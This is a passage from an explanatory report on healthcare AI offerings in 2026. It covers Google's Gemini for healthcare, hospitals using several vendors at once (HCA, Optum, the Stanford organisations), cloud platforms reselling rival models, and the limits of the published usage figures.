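Many hospitals are buying from several companies, so "race" is also misleading in suggesting that they will choose one winner. HCA Healthcare was a launch customer of both ChatGPT for Healthcare and Gemini for healthcare. Optum announced its partnership with Anthropic in July and appeared on Google's list in November. Three organisations connected with Stanford University appear on different lists: Stanford Health Care for Claude, Stanford Medicine Children's Health for ChatGPT, and Stanford School of Medicine for Gemini. A large organisation can use one model for billing and another for research, or try several before choosing.

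### Gemini for healthcare

Google launched its service for organisations on November 10, only as a preview in the United States. *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) describes it as a version of Google's AI agent for clinical and administrative work. It comes with five skills for tasks such as summarising records, preparing for appointments and checking insurance benefits, and organisations can add their own. *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare to Cut Administrative Burden* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists prior authorization review, the task for which Anthropic wrote its sample skill.

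The Gemini agent can read records in Epic and Oracle Health but can't change them, so a doctor or nurse has to make any edits. Gemini therefore can't put a wrong dose in a chart by itself, but a hurried nurse could still copy one from its summary.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, argued in *Introducing Gemini for healthcare* (2026) that "a general AI model is not enough" because records, coverage policies and medical evidence are in separate systems. Anthropic had made much the same argument in January, when it presented its launch as a set of connections. John D'Angelo, Northwell's chief executive, hopes that connecting records will save money. He told Gioino (*Google launches Gemini for healthcare*, 2026) that scattered records lead to repeat scans and wasted spending. Gemini could prevent a repeat scan if the first one is in a system it can read, but a doctor may still order another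 if the patient had the first at an unconnected hospital.

Google lets customers choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as its own. It sends simple administrative tasks to cheaper models and complex clinical work to stronger ones. A hospital could therefore buy Gemini for healthcare and use Claude for some of the work. Both Google and Anthropic would then probably earn money, and the hospital would again need to check whose BAA applies.

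The other large cloud companies also sell competitors' models. Microsoft offers Claude through its Foundry service alongside its own medical assistant, Dragon Copilot, which now includes the DAX Copilot scribe from the UCLA trial. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, and patients of its One Medical clinics can connect their records to ChatGPT.

### Usage figures

OpenAI has published the largest usage figures. It reported that 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions in January and more than 300 million did in July. These figures cover all of ChatGPT worldwide, not just ChatGPT Health, so they include people who ask about a sore throat without connecting any health records.

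*Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Banner Health had more than 22,000 clinical providers on its Claude platform and that 85% of users were working faster. Those figures date from launch day, so they describe Banner's use of Claude before the launch. None of the three companies appears to have published how many people have connected medical records or how many hospital staff regularly use the new products.
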